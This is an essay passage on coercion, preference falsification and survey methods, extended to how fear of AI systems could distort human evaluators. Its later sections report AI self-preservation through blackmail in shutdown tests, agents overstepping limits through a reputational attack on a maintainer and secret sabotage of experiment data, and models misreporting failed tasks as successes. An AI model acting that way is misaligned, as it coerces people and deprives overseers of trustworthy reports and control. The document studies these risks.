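Williams seems to have been concerned with rulers who use their power over people. As Aytac notes, the philosopher Philip Pettit thinks that merely having arbitrary power over others is enough to dominate them. Pettit set out this view in *Republicanism* (1997), which defines freedom as non-domination. On this view, a person is unfree if somebody else could interfere in her choices at will, without having to take her interests into account.

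The standard example is a slave whose kind master never beats him or gives him an unwelcome order. Pettit thinks the slave is plainly not free, because everything he does depends on the master's continued goodwill. He would be free only if freedom meant nothing more than the absence of interference. As it is, he has reason to watch the master's moods, flatter him and keep unwelcome opinions to himself. If he does this well, the master may interfere even less, but it would be strange to say that this made the slave free.

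This helps explain why a powerful person can receive insincere praise without threatening anyone or wanting to be praised. The master might sincerely ask for the slave's honest opinion of him, but the slave would still know that the master could punish an answer he disliked and that nobody would stop him.

An obvious objection is that this condemns every great inequality of power. A very strong man could overpower most of his neighbours, and a majority could gang up on any one person. The philosopher Thomas Simpson made the second point in a 2017 article, arguing that if the mere ability to interfere destroys freedom, nobody could be free. Laws and courts don't solve the problem, because they depend on the cooperation of the same people who might gang up.

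Pettit replies that power dominates people only if they have no control over it. A judge has far more power than a defendant, but she has to follow the law and give reasons, and a higher court can overrule her. He thinks people have enough protection when they can look others in the eye without good reason for fear or deference. This answers the objection about strong neighbours and judges fairly well, but it works less well against Simpson's majority, because nobody above the people as a whole can hold them back. Perhaps domination comes in degrees, and a power that takes millions of people to use is less threatening than one a master can use on a whim.

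Even if Pettit is right about freedom, domination is not a reliable sign of insincerity. A slave who is sure of his master's kindness might speak his mind, and he would still be dominated. Someone may constantly flatter an official who has no power over him because he wrongly thinks the official can ruin him. What people say depends on how much power they think others have and how they expect others to use it.

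Steingrüber and Baum (2025), in *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects*, quote the concern that aligning AI with one moral outlook could lead to "unjust value imposition or even domination". They ask whether this could amount to coercion, using the example of an AI assistant that refuses to buy meat for its user because its values forbid it. They think that if this is coercion, the coercer is whoever chose the values and the AI is only the means, much as an abusive partner can control someone through her bank account.

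Steingrüber and Baum argue that this is coercion only if the user has no good alternative. Someone who can easily use a different assistant, or go to the shop herself, is no worse off than a customer whose local supermarket sells only vegan food. If everybody had to shop through the same assistant, she might be unable to buy meat. They therefore recommend preventing AI monopolies. Their argument is similar to Hume's point about the ship, since continued use of a system is little evidence that people accept its rules if they can't practically leave.

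Another proposal is to let the people affected vote on an AI's values, which might justify restrictions that some users dislike. But someone has to choose the voting rules first, and people who dislike the rules may reasonably reject them. People might also agree on so little that the developer would have to add further values without their consent.

### Coercing a state and coercing its representative

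One frightened official can also sign a treaty on behalf of millions of people. The main rules of international law on this are in the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, which treats threats against the official and threats against the country separately. Under Article 51, a state's consent to a treaty has no legal effect if someone obtained it by coercing the state's representative through acts or threats against him. Under Article 52, a treaty is void if someone obtained it by threatening or using force in violation of the principles of the United Nations Charter.

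The International Law Commission, the UN body that drafted these rules, explained in its commentary that Article 51 covers threats against the representative as an individual, such as a threat to ruin his career by exposing a private indiscretion or to hurt a member of his family. If he signs to protect himself or his family, his signature doesn't express his country's decision, even though the country may be in no danger and the treaty might be good for it.

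Article 52 can apply even when a country's representative is calm. Suppose a powerful neighbour threatens to bomb his country's cities unless his country gives up a province. He consults his government, which decides that losing the province is the lesser evil, and he signs the treaty as instructed. He has represented his country faithfully, but his country made its decision under an unlawful threat.

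Both kinds of pressure can occur together. In March 1939, German leaders kept the Czechoslovak president, Emil Hácha, in talks in Berlin until the early hours, and Hermann Göring threatened to bomb Prague. Hácha collapsed, doctors revived him, and he signed away his country's independence.

For a long time, international law voided treaties obtained by coercing a state's representative, but not those obtained by coercing the state itself. This largely matched Hobbes's view that a weaker prince must keep a peace he accepted out of fear. Otherwise, few peace treaties would have bound the losing side. The rule became harder to defend once states agreed to outlaw aggressive war. Article 52 is now closer to Locke's position, because it applies only when the force was unlawful. A country that starts a war and loses can't escape the peace treaty just because it was afraid of the countries that lawfully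 defended themselves.

The rule also leaves out economic and political pressure. Nineteen states wanted Article 52 to cover it, but other governments feared that this would put too many treaties in doubt. The conference settled for a separate declaration condemning such pressure. As in *Times Travel*, a weaker party may therefore have to keep an agreement that it had little choice about making.

In contract law, the victim of a threat can usually choose to keep the contract. But a treaty that falls under either article is void from the start, and the state can't make it valid by accepting it later. The Commission wanted a state that had escaped the threat to be able to decide again as an equal. If the state still wants the same terms, it can make a new treaty.

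These rules suggest a useful distinction between coercing the public and coercing an evaluator who approves AI systems on its behalf, although few evaluators have formal authority to do so. An AI that threatens to publish an evaluator's letters is coercing the representative. Her approval then doesn't express the public's decision, even if the public was never under pressure. She can't fix this by later deciding that she is content with what she signed, because the decision wasn't hers alone. The remedy is for someone who isn't under threat to make the decision again.

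Suppose instead that an AI threatened to shut down a city's hospitals unless the evaluator approved its release. She might have no fear for herself, consult everyone she should, and conclude that approval would save lives. Replacing her with a braver evaluator wouldn't help, because anyone who represented the city faithfully would face the same threat.

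## How fear changes reported approval

The subjects of Hume's usurper praised him in public and hated him in private, and none of them knew how many others felt the same. The economist Timur Kuran developed a theory of such situations, most fully in *Private Truths, Public Lies* (1995). He used the term "preference falsification" for misstating one's views for fear of social or political consequences. The disapproval of neighbours can be enough, so people also falsify their preferences in democracies.

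### Private and public opinion

Kuran distinguishes what a person privately wants from what she says she wants. She is more likely to speak honestly if lying bothers her, if the penalty for honesty is small, or if many others are already speaking out, since a government can't easily punish everyone. So each person has a threshold, which is the share of the population that must openly oppose the government before she will too.

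In a 1991 article on the revolutions in Eastern Europe, Kuran imagined ten people with thresholds of 0, 20, 20, 30, 40, 50, 60, 70, 80 and 100 per cent. The person with a threshold of 0 opposes the government whatever the others do, so open opposition stands at 10 per cent. That is too low for the other nine, who support the government in public. Then something, perhaps a bad encounter with an official, lowers one person's threshold from 20 to 10. She speaks out, which raises open opposition to 20 per cent and brings in the next person, who brings in another, until nine of the ten openly oppose the government, even though a poll taken the day before would have shown 90 per cent support.

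The pollster would have got the same result if all nine supporters had been sincere, but then one angry woman would have changed nothing. Blair, Coppock and Moor (2020), in *When to Worry about Sensitivity Bias*, mention an account of the fall of the Berlin Wall in which small protests in Leipzig showed East Germans how many of them disliked the regime. That account fits Kuran's model, but because nobody can observe thresholds, the model is much better at explaining a collapse afterwards than at predicting one.

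Some people may abandon a failing ruler because they have changed their minds, so a sudden collapse in support doesn't prove that the earlier support was fake. Buckley, Marquardt and colleagues (2022), in *Endogenous Popularity*, found that Russians' support for Vladimir Putin depends partly on how popular they think he is, and that the changes in their support appear to be sincere.

Kuran's model could also apply to a panel of evaluators. If each evaluator will object to an AI only after someone else has, they may all approve it even though most have doubts.

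### The list experiment

Asking frightened people whether they are lying is unlikely to help, because they have as much reason to hide their fear as their opinions. Researchers often use a list experiment instead, which hides each person's answer but still allows an estimate for the whole group.

Suppose a pollster wants to know how many people support a feared president. She divides twenty people at random into two groups of ten.

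1. She shows one group three harmless statements: "I own a bicycle", "I drink tea every day" and "I enjoy football". Each person tells her how many of the statements are true, but not which ones. The ten answers add up to 14, an average of 1.4.
2. She shows the other group the same statements plus "I support the president". Their answers add up to 20, an average of 2.0.
3. She subtracts one average from the other. Random groups should contain about as many cyclists, tea drinkers and football fans as each other, so she attributes the extra 0.6 per person to the fourth statement and estimates that 60 per cent support the president.

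If 80 per cent say they support him when she asks directly, she has an estimate of 20 percentage points for preference falsification.

Someone who sees four statements and answers "two" hasn't revealed for certain whether she supports the president. An answer of "none" or "four" would reveal it, so researchers try to choose harmless statements that few people would accept or reject as a whole set. A very suspicious person may still add one to her count to be safe, in which case even the list experiment will overstate the president's support.

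Twenty people are too few, because one group could easily contain more cyclists by chance. Even large list experiments are imprecise, because only half the sample sees the sensitive statement and the harmless statements add noise. Blair and colleagues calculate that with 2,000 people, the standard error (a measure of chance error) is about 4.1 percentage points for a typical list experiment and 1.1 for a direct question. A list experiment would need about 28,000 people to match the direct question's precision. With 1,000 people, the direct question is usually closer to the truth unless falsification exceeds 5.6 percentage points, a figure corrected in a later *Errata*.

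### Putin's popularity

Frye, Gehlbach and colleagues (2017), in *Is Putin's popularity real?*, used this method in Russia in January and March 2015, with about 1,600 people each time. In January, people shown one list of three politicians said they supported 1.11 of them on average, and people shown the same list with Putin added said they supported 1.92. The difference implies that 81 per cent supported Putin, compared with 86 per cent when interviewers asked directly. The researchers concluded that his popularity was mostly real.

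Frye, Gehlbach and colleagues returned to the question in *Is Putin's popularity (still) real* (2023). By then Russia had become more repressive, and the opposition leader Alexei Navalny had been poisoned and arrested. In surveys between November 2020 and June 2021, estimates of Putin's support from list experiments were 9 to 23 percentage points lower than those from direct questions. On the face of it, many Russians had started lying about whether they supported him, and his true support might have been below half.

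But Frye and colleagues also ran placebo experiments that replaced Putin with people Russians had no obvious reason to fear criticising. These were the Cuban leader Fidel Castro, the long-dead Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev and Pavel Grudinin, a businessman who had run for president as a Communist. The table gives some results, with 95 per cent confidence intervals for the list estimates.

| Person and date | Asked directly | List estimate |
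|---|---|---|
| Putin, January 2015 | 86% | 81% (70–91%) |
| Putin, June 2021 | 69% | 46% (36–56%) |
| Castro, March 2021 | 56% | 34% (25–44%) |
| Brezhnev, June 2021 | 61% | 39% (30–47%) |
| Grudinin, June 2021 | 30% | 18% (10–26%) |
| Navalny, March 2021 | 22% | 23% (15–30%) |
| Putin, June 2022 | 84% | 63% (54–72%) |
| Castro, June 2022 | 54% | 40% (32–49%) |

In 2021 the gap for Castro was about as large as the gap for Putin, and Russians are unlikely to have been equally afraid of both. Frye and colleagues suspect artificial deflation, a tendency for people to undercount more as a list gets longer. This would make almost anyone look less popular in a list experiment, even without fear. Careless answering can't be the whole explanation, because it would pull estimates towards 50 per cent, and the estimates for Castro and Brezhnev were well below that.

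A crude correction is to subtract Castro's gap from Putin's. For June 2022 this leaves 21 − 14 = 7 points of possible falsification, with a margin of error of about 12 points. Frye and colleagues also tried lists of everyday statements, such as "I am satisfied with my income level", in place of politicians' names. With those lists the gap was 29 points for Putin and 31 for Castro, so the same subtraction leaves nothing to attribute to fear. They think Putin was most plausibly about as popular as the polls suggested, though they can't rule out some falsification.

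If list experiments make everyone look less popular, Navalny's list estimate should have been well below the direct one, but the two were about the same. Perhaps some people were afraid to admit they supported him, and undercounting offset the extra support that the list revealed. So the placebo results weaken the case that Russians were faking approval of Putin, but they also suggest that some were hiding their support for his main opponent.

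List experiments can still help measure changes over time. Between June 2021 and June 2022, Putin's support rose by about 15 points on both measures. If undercounting was equally common in both years, his popularity really increased after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine.

### Support for the war in Ukraine

*Do Russians tell the truth when they say they support the war* (Chapkovski and Schaub, 2022) reports an online survey of 3,000 Russians in April 2022. When asked directly, 68 per cent said they supported the actions of the Russian armed forces in Ukraine, while the list estimate was 53 per cent. The respondents were younger, more urban and better educated than Russians in general. Weighting by age, sex and education raised the two figures to 71 and 61 per cent, although the researchers doubted that this made the sample representative. *Solid support or secret dissent* (Chapkovski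 and Schaub, 2022), which used different data, also found a gap of about 10 points.

Some of that gap could be undercounting. But Chapkovski and Schaub also divided their original sample by willingness to take risks. Among cautious people, 66 per cent expressed support when asked directly, while the list estimate was 46 per cent. Among risk-takers, the two methods gave similar results. Fear would produce that pattern, but undercounting would produce it only if cautious people were worse at counting.

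Fear probably wasn't the only cause. In a further experiment, 87 per cent of people who got most of their news from television said they supported the war, but the list estimate of their support was close to that for other people. The researchers took this as a sign that some of these viewers were repeating what they thought was the socially acceptable view.

### Trust in the Chinese government

Nicholson and Huang (2023), in *Making the List*, surveyed 1,602 Chinese internet users in 2018. When asked directly, 90.4 per cent said they trusted the central government, while the estimate from a list experiment was 76.7 per cent. The confidence interval for the list estimate, 56 to 97 per cent, is entirely above half but includes the direct figure, so the result is good evidence that most respondents trusted the government and poor evidence that any of them lied about it. For local government,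 72.3 per cent reported trust when asked directly, and the list estimate was 67 per cent.

Respondents were much less enthusiastic about the recent abolition of the presidential term limit. Excluding neutral answers, 59.6 per cent said they supported it when asked directly, compared with an estimated 37 per cent in the list experiment. Nicholson and Huang also found that people who generally adapt their behaviour to make a good impression overstated their trust in the central government more than others did. This suggests that a wish to seem respectable, as well as fear, inflates reported trust.

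Estimates of falsification in China vary widely. Nicholson and Huang cite earlier list experiments on trust in national leaders or the central government that found gaps of 4, 25 and 28 points. In two online surveys in 2020, around 95 per cent of respondents said they supported Xi Jinping's leadership, but list experiments put his support at between 65 and 70 per cent. In the same surveys, few people mentioned fear when asked directly why they wouldn't protest against the government, but the list experiments suggested that fear deterred about 40 per cent of all respondents.

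Li, Lü and colleagues (2026) used far larger samples in *The shadow of social desirability bias*. They estimated from a 2015 list experiment with 12,156 respondents that 23.4 per cent of people trusted county officials (confidence interval 18.4 to 28.4 per cent). In a separate survey the year before, 37.8 per cent of 14,368 people expressed trust when asked directly. The comparison isn't perfect, because the direct survey asked people to rate officials from 0 to 10 and the researchers counted 6 or more as trust. Still, well over half of the people in that survey gave county officials a poor or middling rating to an interviewer's face, so living under an authoritarian government doesn't make people praise everyone in authority.

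Li and colleagues also found that falsification can mislead researchers about what causes approval. When asked directly, people with public health insurance or pensions reported more trust in officials, which made it look as though welfare programmes had increased their trust. This relationship disappeared in the list experiment. Perhaps people with benefits to lose were more careful about what they said.

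### How much fear adds

Blair and colleagues combined 21 estimates of how much people overstate their support for authoritarian regimes. The average was 14.2 points, with a 95 per cent interval of 7 to 21. The effect varies widely with circumstances. They expect about half of true effects to lie between 4.5 and 23.9 points, and 95 per cent to lie between −14 and 42. By contrast, they found no clear falsification when surveys asked about prejudice based on race, religion or sexual orientation, where an honest answer might be embarrassing but is unlikely to lead to prison.

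These calculations assume that people count list items accurately. If undercounting is common, it explains part of the 14 points. But it can't explain another of their results. Across 13 estimates of hidden opposition to authoritarian regimes, list experiments found about 8 points more opposition than direct questions did. Undercounting would have lowered the list estimates, so fear is the more likely explanation. However, the 95 per cent interval runs from zero to 16 points, so there may be no real difference.

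Fear probably inflates approval of authoritarian rulers, typically by a few to about two dozen percentage points. This rarely accounts for all of their approval. Many people seem to approve sincerely of rulers who could hurt them, whatever that implies about the rulers' legitimacy.

Newer methods may eventually provide a check on list experiments. Baik and Shen (2025), in *Retrieving True Preference under Authoritarianism*, use patterns across a person's answers to many questions to separate sincere supporters, open critics and people who may be falsifying their views. This avoids undercounting, but researchers still have to decide which patterns indicate fear.

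### People who don't answer

Frightened people can also refuse to be surveyed. In *Why the Discussion of Putin's Support Has Lost Its Meaning*, Yudin (2024) discusses the common complaint that dissatisfied people don't take part in Russian polls. In Frye and colleagues' surveys from 2020 to 2022, only 43 to 54 per cent of people cooperated. If Putin's opponents were less willing to be interviewed, both the direct and the list estimates of his support would be too high, and comparing them wouldn't reveal the error.

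Karpa (2026), in *Digital Surveillance and Self-Censorship in Autocracies*, tested how fear affects silence among 5,025 people in Kazakhstan. Some read a reminder that the government might be able to see what they did online, others read an assurance that encryption protected their answers, and the rest read only ordinary instructions. They then answered questions about protests, sanctions on Russia and the invasion of Ukraine, and could choose "prefer not to answer".

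The reminder increased refusals by 3.3 percentage points on average, from roughly 30 per cent. This increase measures only the effect of being reminded, since people in all three groups already lived under surveillance. It was about 6 points among people who followed foreign media and 1 point among everyone else.

Apparent approval can rise without anyone lying if critics fall silent more often than supporters. After the reminder, about as many people as before called the invasion justified, but fewer called it unjustified, so support among those who gave an opinion rose from about 37 to 40 per cent. That change is small enough to be chance, but it illustrates the effect. A developer that counts only the verdicts it receives could likewise overestimate approval if evaluators with doubts tend to drop out.

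The assurance of privacy had no measurable effect. Perhaps people didn't believe it, or perhaps it reminded them that somebody might be watching.

### Chile's secret ballot

Votes are better evidence than surveys in one respect, because researchers can compare how people voted before and after it became safe to disagree. In *Land and Power*, Baland and Robinson (2008) studied a reform in Chile that made this comparison possible.

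Many rural Chileans were *inquilinos*, workers who lived on a landlord's estate under long-term and often hereditary arrangements. Their jobs were worth more than any they could easily find elsewhere, so they had a lot to lose if the landlord dismissed them. Before 1958 the parties supplied their own ballot papers, which made it easy for a landlord to see how his workers voted. He could give them his preferred party's ballot and threaten to withdraw their privileges if they used another. In May 1958 Chile introduced an official ballot that people marked in secret.

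Before the reform, right-wing parties, which traditionally represented the landowners, did much better where these relationships were common. After it, Baland and Robinson write, the difference between those places and the rest of the country "completely disappeared".

Baland and Robinson infer that the landlords had been controlling their workers' votes. Another change in rural politics at the same time could explain the result only if it affected the landlords' districts in particular, and by just enough to erase their difference from other districts.

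Land prices fell by about 26 per cent in the areas where these relationships predominated, according to a follow-up study whose abstract Bellemare quotes in *Land and Politics*. Buyers had apparently been paying for control of the votes that came with an estate.

After 1958, the landlords could still dismiss their workers, but they no longer knew whom to punish for their votes. Before then, they had influenced votes without needing to threaten violence. Withdrawing a privilege may be lawful, as the airline's pressure was in *Times Travel*, but it can still make a vote useless as evidence of what the voter wants.

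### Yes men

People may also distort their reports when nobody is threatening them and their superior sincerely wants the truth. The economist Canice Prendergast showed how in his 1993 article "A Theory of Yes Men". In his model, a manager pays a worker to investigate something, such as whether a project will succeed, but can't observe her effort or check her answer against the facts. He does have a rough opinion of his own, and if she investigates properly, her findings should tend to agree with it, because both depend on the truth. So he rewards her for agreeing with him.

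This works well as long as she has no idea what he thinks. Once she can guess, she does better by shading her report towards his opinion. In a simplified version, if her own research points to $s$ and she guesses that he believes $h$, her best report is

$$r = (1-w)s + wh,$$

where $w$ lies between 0 and 1 and rises with the accuracy of her guess. Suppose her research gives a project a 40 per cent chance of success, she guesses that he would say 60, and $w$ is 0.75. She reports 55 per cent. The manager sees a report close to his own view and takes it as independent confirmation, although her research pointed the other way.

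A manager could remove a worker's temptation to agree with him by paying her a fixed salary, but then she would have less reason to investigate at all. Prendergast argues that a manager who can't check the facts has to trade honesty against effort. Asking for candour doesn't solve this, because the worker still earns more by agreeing.

A developer would face the same problem if it paid raters according to how often they agreed with a senior reviewer. If that reviewer had come to rely on the AI's own analysis, the developer would be paying raters to predict the AI's evaluation of itself.

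## Evaluators facing AI systems

People who flatter a president, a landlord or a manager fear another person, but an evaluator who fears an AI is judging a machine, which she may be quite sure has no feelings to hurt. Researchers have been testing whether people judge machines more leniently since the 1990s, although they began by studying politeness rather than fear.

### Politeness to computers

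People usually judge someone's performance more kindly when that person asks them about it than when a third party does. Nass, Moon and Carney (1999), in *Are People Polite to Computers?*, tested whether people treat computers the same way. Thirty people did a task with a text-based computer and then rated its performance, ten on the same computer, ten on an identical one and ten on paper. Those who answered on the same computer gave higher and more uniform ratings than either other group. A second experiment, with thirty people and computers that spoke, had the same result.

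Ten people per group is very few. In *The CASA theory no longer applies to desktop computers*, Heyselaar (2023) repeated the text-based experiment with 132 people, following the script Nass's group had used in the 1990s. The computer taught each person 20 facts about American culture, gave a test, told everyone they had got the same 8 of 12 answers right, and praised its own teaching. People then rated the computer, either on that machine or on an identical one next door. The average rating was 5.7 on both machines, whereas in the original experiment it was 5.6 on the same machine and 4.5 on the other.

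Heyselaar's explanation is that people are polite to a machine while it is new to them and stop once it becomes ordinary. But she also raises the possibility that people in 2022 assumed the two computers were connected, and so were equally polite on both. An evaluator might similarly assume that an AI will see her verdict wherever she enters it.

FORRT's *Are People Polite to Computers?*, an entry in a database of replications, lists a single attempt to replicate the 1999 paper and marks it as failed. In that experiment, by Leichtmann and Nitsch (2020), 107 students chatted with a humanoid robot for about a minute and a half. They then rated it aloud to the same robot, to a different robot or to a tablet computer, and the ratings did not differ significantly. The experiment was too small to rule out a modest effect. *One size fits all?* reports a related failure, in which people did not treat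 robots as considerately as they treat other people.

The large effect found in the 1990s has not held up for desktop computers or simple robots. This is only weak evidence about current AI systems, which are newer and far better at conversation. Heyselaar expects people to be polite to chatbots for now, but to stop as they get used to them.

### Politeness, trust and fear

Politeness, trust and fear could each raise an AI's ratings, but under different conditions. A polite evaluator softens her verdict if she thinks the AI will learn of it. An evaluator who trusts the AI's competence gives the same verdict whether or not the AI will see it, because she believes what she is saying. A frightened evaluator has a reason to soften her verdict only if the AI can both learn what she said and retaliate.

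An experiment could use this to separate them. Everyone would read the same answers from the same AI, but the researchers would tell some people that it could see their ratings, and some that it decided who got further paid work. If $R$ is the average rating in each group, the effect of fear is roughly

$$(R_{\text{seen, powerful}} - R_{\text{hidden, powerful}}) - (R_{\text{seen, harmless}} - R_{\text{hidden, harmless}}).$$

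Suppose the four averages, in that order, were 7.4, 6.5, 6.3 and 6.0. Letting the AI see the ratings would then add 0.9 points when people think it is powerful and 0.3 when they think it is harmless. The 0.3 looks like politeness, and the remaining 0.6 of the 0.9 looks like fear. People would also have rated the powerful AI half a point higher when it couldn't see their answers, perhaps because power made it seem more competent. The 0.6 would probably underestimate the effect of fear in serious cases, since no ethics committee would let researchers convince people that an AI might ruin them.

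The experiments on politeness didn't vary how powerful people thought the machine was, so they can't be used to separate out the effect of fear in this way. An MIT Media Lab study described in Scientific American comes a little closer, because it varied what people believed about a program's motives. People who expected a caring AI reported a better experience than people who expected one with bad intentions, though all of them used the same program, so belief alone can change a verdict. The harsher verdicts make sense if the people who expected bad intentions thought the program was unpleasant but had no power over them. Someone who thought it could hurt her might have the same low opinion of it but report a higher one.

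Asking people how they would rate an AI they were afraid of wouldn't be enough, because the people in Sommers and Bohns's experiments were bad at predicting compliance.

### How training could reward intimidation

When a developer trains an AI on human ratings and frightened raters give higher scores, the training will favour whatever frightened them. This can happen even if the AI doesn't want to frighten anyone, and the developer may not notice because it sees only the rising scores.

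Menacing people would normally be a bad way to earn high scores, because most raters would mark it down. Suppose a menacing answer gains $b$ points from each rater it frightens and loses $a$ points from each rater it merely annoys. If a share $f$ of raters are frightened, the average change in score is

$$fb - (1-f)a,$$

which is positive only when $f > a/(a+b)$. If annoyed raters take off three points and frightened ones add one, more than three-quarters of raters would have to be frightened before menace paid.

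That protection disappears if the AI can tell which raters are easily frightened. It can then intimidate only them and avoid losing $a$ points, so even a tiny $f$ is enough. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, found that models can learn to pick out susceptible users. They further trained a small, safety-trained model on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks from users simulated by other AI models. In one setting, the model tried to book a trip and the booking tool failed. Users tended to react badly to news of the error, so the model learned to claim that the booking had gone through, or to talk them out of travelling. Such harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds of training.

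In another setting, the model acted as a therapist. The researchers made some users gullible and dependent on the chatbot, and these users rewarded it for encouraging their worst impulses. The other users were independent and preferred sensible advice. Even when only 2 per cent of users were gullible, the model learned to identify them from the information it had about them and encourage their harmful behaviour, while still behaving properly with nearly everyone else. A developer who sampled a few dozen conversations would probably have seen nothing wrong.

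Williams and colleagues also found the harmful behaviour hard to remove. Mixing safety examples into the training barely reduced it but improved the model's scores on safety tests. Using another AI model to filter out bad conversations worked somewhat better, though it sometimes taught the model subtler manipulation.

The behaviours they list include lying, flattery and manipulation, but not threats. They also built users who would reward manipulation, so the experiment is evidence of what training does when users are exploitable, not of how common such users are. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) comes closer to ordinary practice. It studied real human evaluators and how models learn to mislead them as an unintended result of training on imperfect feedback. A survey, *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), adds that a model trained on harmless-looking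 shortcuts can learn to treat the evaluator as something separate from the task. Anything that makes the evaluator approve, including fear, could then be useful to the model.

### Whether a model would learn to threaten raters

*And All the Shoggoths Merely Players* is a dialogue about AI risk between an optimist, Simplicia, and a pessimist, Doomimir. Doomimir argues that raters make mistakes, so training will favour models that predict what earns a thumbs-up over models that share our aims. Simplicia replies that training can work despite many mistakes. A program that learns to read handwritten digits still works well when its training data has twenty random labels for every correct one, provided no single wrong label appears as often as the right one.

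This is reassuring if raters make different mistakes, but frightened raters all make the same one, so the wrong label could easily be the most common one on the answers that frighten them.

The argument continued in the comments below the dialogue, in the same two voices, and turned to threats. Simplicia thinks a model is unlikely to start threatening or bribing its raters because that is so far from what it does before training. Developers usually penalise a model for straying. They train it to maximise

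$$\mathbb{E}[r(y)] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0),$$

where $r(y)$ is the reward for answer $y$, $\pi_0$ is the model before this training, $\pi$ is the model afterwards, and $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how differently the two behave. A larger $\beta$ keeps the model closer to where it started. The best possible result of this training gives each answer a probability proportional to

$$\pi_0(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta}.$$

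If threats earn $5\beta$ more reward than any other answer, training multiplies their odds by $e^5$, or about 148. A model that made a threat once in a million answers before training would then make one in about 6,700. If it made one in a thousand before training, threats would rise to about 13 per cent of its answers. Simplicia's argument therefore depends on how rare threats are before training.

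Doomimir's side replied that the internet is full of threats, so threats won't be nearly impossible for a model trained on it. It also argued that models don't threaten raters because threats don't work. The rater knows that the model can't hurt her, and tricking her is easier. The commenter recalled a Boy Scouts exercise in which people had to get a partner to open a closed fist. Threats and empty promises failed, but one person succeeded by handing over a dollar and another by pretending that the exercise was over.

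The second reply is more persuasive but not very reassuring, because it assumes raters think the AI is harmless. A rater who believed the AI could publish her private letters would be much easier to threaten.

Simplicia is probably right about raters who score ordinary chatbot answers. An explicit threat would be very rare, most raters would mark it down, and somebody would report it. The argument is weaker for agents, meaning AI systems that carry out long tasks with access to files, email and other software. They come across private information as they work, and they can act on it.

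An agent could influence an evaluator without making an explicit threat. Suppose it mentions, in an honest summary of its work, that it has read the evaluator's inbox. Agents ordinarily report such things, so at the start of training the agent is much more likely to write this than a threat. If evaluators who read such sentences gave slightly higher scores, training could make the sentences more common, and each one would look like good reporting.

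### The attack on a matplotlib maintainer

In February 2026 an AI agent apparently tried to punish Scott Shambaugh for rejecting its work. Shambaugh is a volunteer maintainer of matplotlib, a free charting library downloaded about 130 million times a month. Maintainers review proposed code changes and decide whether to accept them. An account called MJ Rathbun proposed a change in response to a request for a minor speed improvement, which the project had labelled as suitable for beginners (Willison, 2026). The account seemed to belong to an agent running on OpenClaw, free software that lets AI models act on a person's behalf with little supervision. Shambaugh rejected the change because matplotlib requires a human who can show that they understand any new code.

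The agent responded with a blog post of about 1,100 words that named Shambaugh, accused him of prejudice and claimed that he felt threatened by AI. In his account, which the AI Incident Database reprinted as *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (2026), Shambaugh says the agent had looked through his past contributions for signs of hypocrisy, searched the internet for personal information and presented invented details as facts. He thought it was trying to bully its way into the software by attacking his reputation.

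Shambaugh called the attack "ineffectual", and the agent later apologised, though it went on submitting code to other projects. It probably helped that he was applying a rule his team had already agreed on. He worried about people in a weaker position, and thought the same attack would already work on the right person. He also asked what an AI could have made him do if it had found something he wanted to hide.

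Some people doubted that an AI had acted alone. 404 Media wrote of an "alleged AI agent" and pointed out that humans had been posing as agents on Moltbook, a social network for AI systems. In mid-February the agent's operator came forward anonymously, called the project a "social experiment" and apologised, according to The Decoder. The operator denied ordering the post or reading it before it went up, and said they had given the agent very little guidance. When the agent reported a comment on its work, the operator usually replied with something like "you respond, dont ask me".

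In a follow-up, also reprinted by the AI Incident Database, Shambaugh estimated a 75 per cent chance that the agent had acted on its own, a 20 per cent chance that the operator had directed or approved the attack, and a 5 per cent chance that a human was pretending to be an AI. The agent had been active for 59 hours without a break and had produced long posts faster than a person could have researched them. But nobody could verify the claims of the operator, who had left the agent running for six days after the attack.

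The operator also shared the file that defined the agent's personality. The file described the agent as a "scientific programming God" and included the line "Don't stand down", but it had no instruction to attack anyone. The file's "only real rule" included an instruction not to be an asshole.

Shambaugh had no warning before he refused, so he was under no pressure to approve the code. But a maintainer who has read about his case knows that refusing an agent's request could bring a public attack, which puts her in much the same position as the evaluator who hears from colleagues that an AI retaliates. She can feel this pressure without knowing whether this particular agent would attack her, or whether a human was behind the first attack. She may also have nobody to complain to, since Shambaugh found it practically impossible to discover whose computer such an agent was running on.

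### Tests of blackmail

In 2025 Anthropic placed AI models in a simulated company, where they learned that an executive was about to shut them down and was having an affair. Claude Opus 4 blackmailed the executive in 96 per cent of runs, Gemini 2.5 Pro in 95 per cent, GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 Beta in 80 per cent each, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79 per cent. Fortune (2025) noted that an earlier, similar Anthropic test of Claude Opus 4 left the model only two real options, to accept being replaced or to attempt blackmail. Rates from such tests are weak evidence of how often a model would blackmail anyone in ordinary work, but they do suggest that a model might sometimes make threats.

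*Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026) describes a later study in which Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok-4 used sensitive information to pressure people even when nothing threatened the models or their goals. If that finding holds up, an AI might use an evaluator's letters against her simply because it has them, and a developer couldn't prevent this just by removing the AI's reasons to resist her.

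Newer models have done better. Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) write in *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* that Anthropic has reported substantial progress on the original blackmail tests. In *AM-Bench*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran ten models through 35 workplace scenarios, 25 times each. Claude Sonnet 4.6 almost never misbehaved, while Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro misbehaved most often. The scenarios cover deception, sabotage and other misconduct as well as coercion, so the results aren't rates of blackmail. They are more realistic than the earlier tests because they have no urgent deadlines and the models discover the threat to their goals during routine tasks.

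Falling rates are good news, but a model may behave better when it suspects a test. *Hofstadter-Mobius Loops* reports that in the original blackmail experiments, models blackmailed more often when their written reasoning treated the situation as real, and that they often disobeyed direct instructions not to cause harm.

A model can also get its way without threatening anyone, and if it can secretly undo a decision, it has less reason to intimidate the person who made it. In one of the simulations run by Lynch and colleagues, Gemini 3.1 Pro objected to an experiment that its team had decided to go ahead with. It reasoned that if it cancelled the job openly, people would restart the job. So it secretly replaced the experiment's data with zeros, let the job run and reported success. It interfered without permission in 19 of 20 runs, and hid what it had done in 11 of them.

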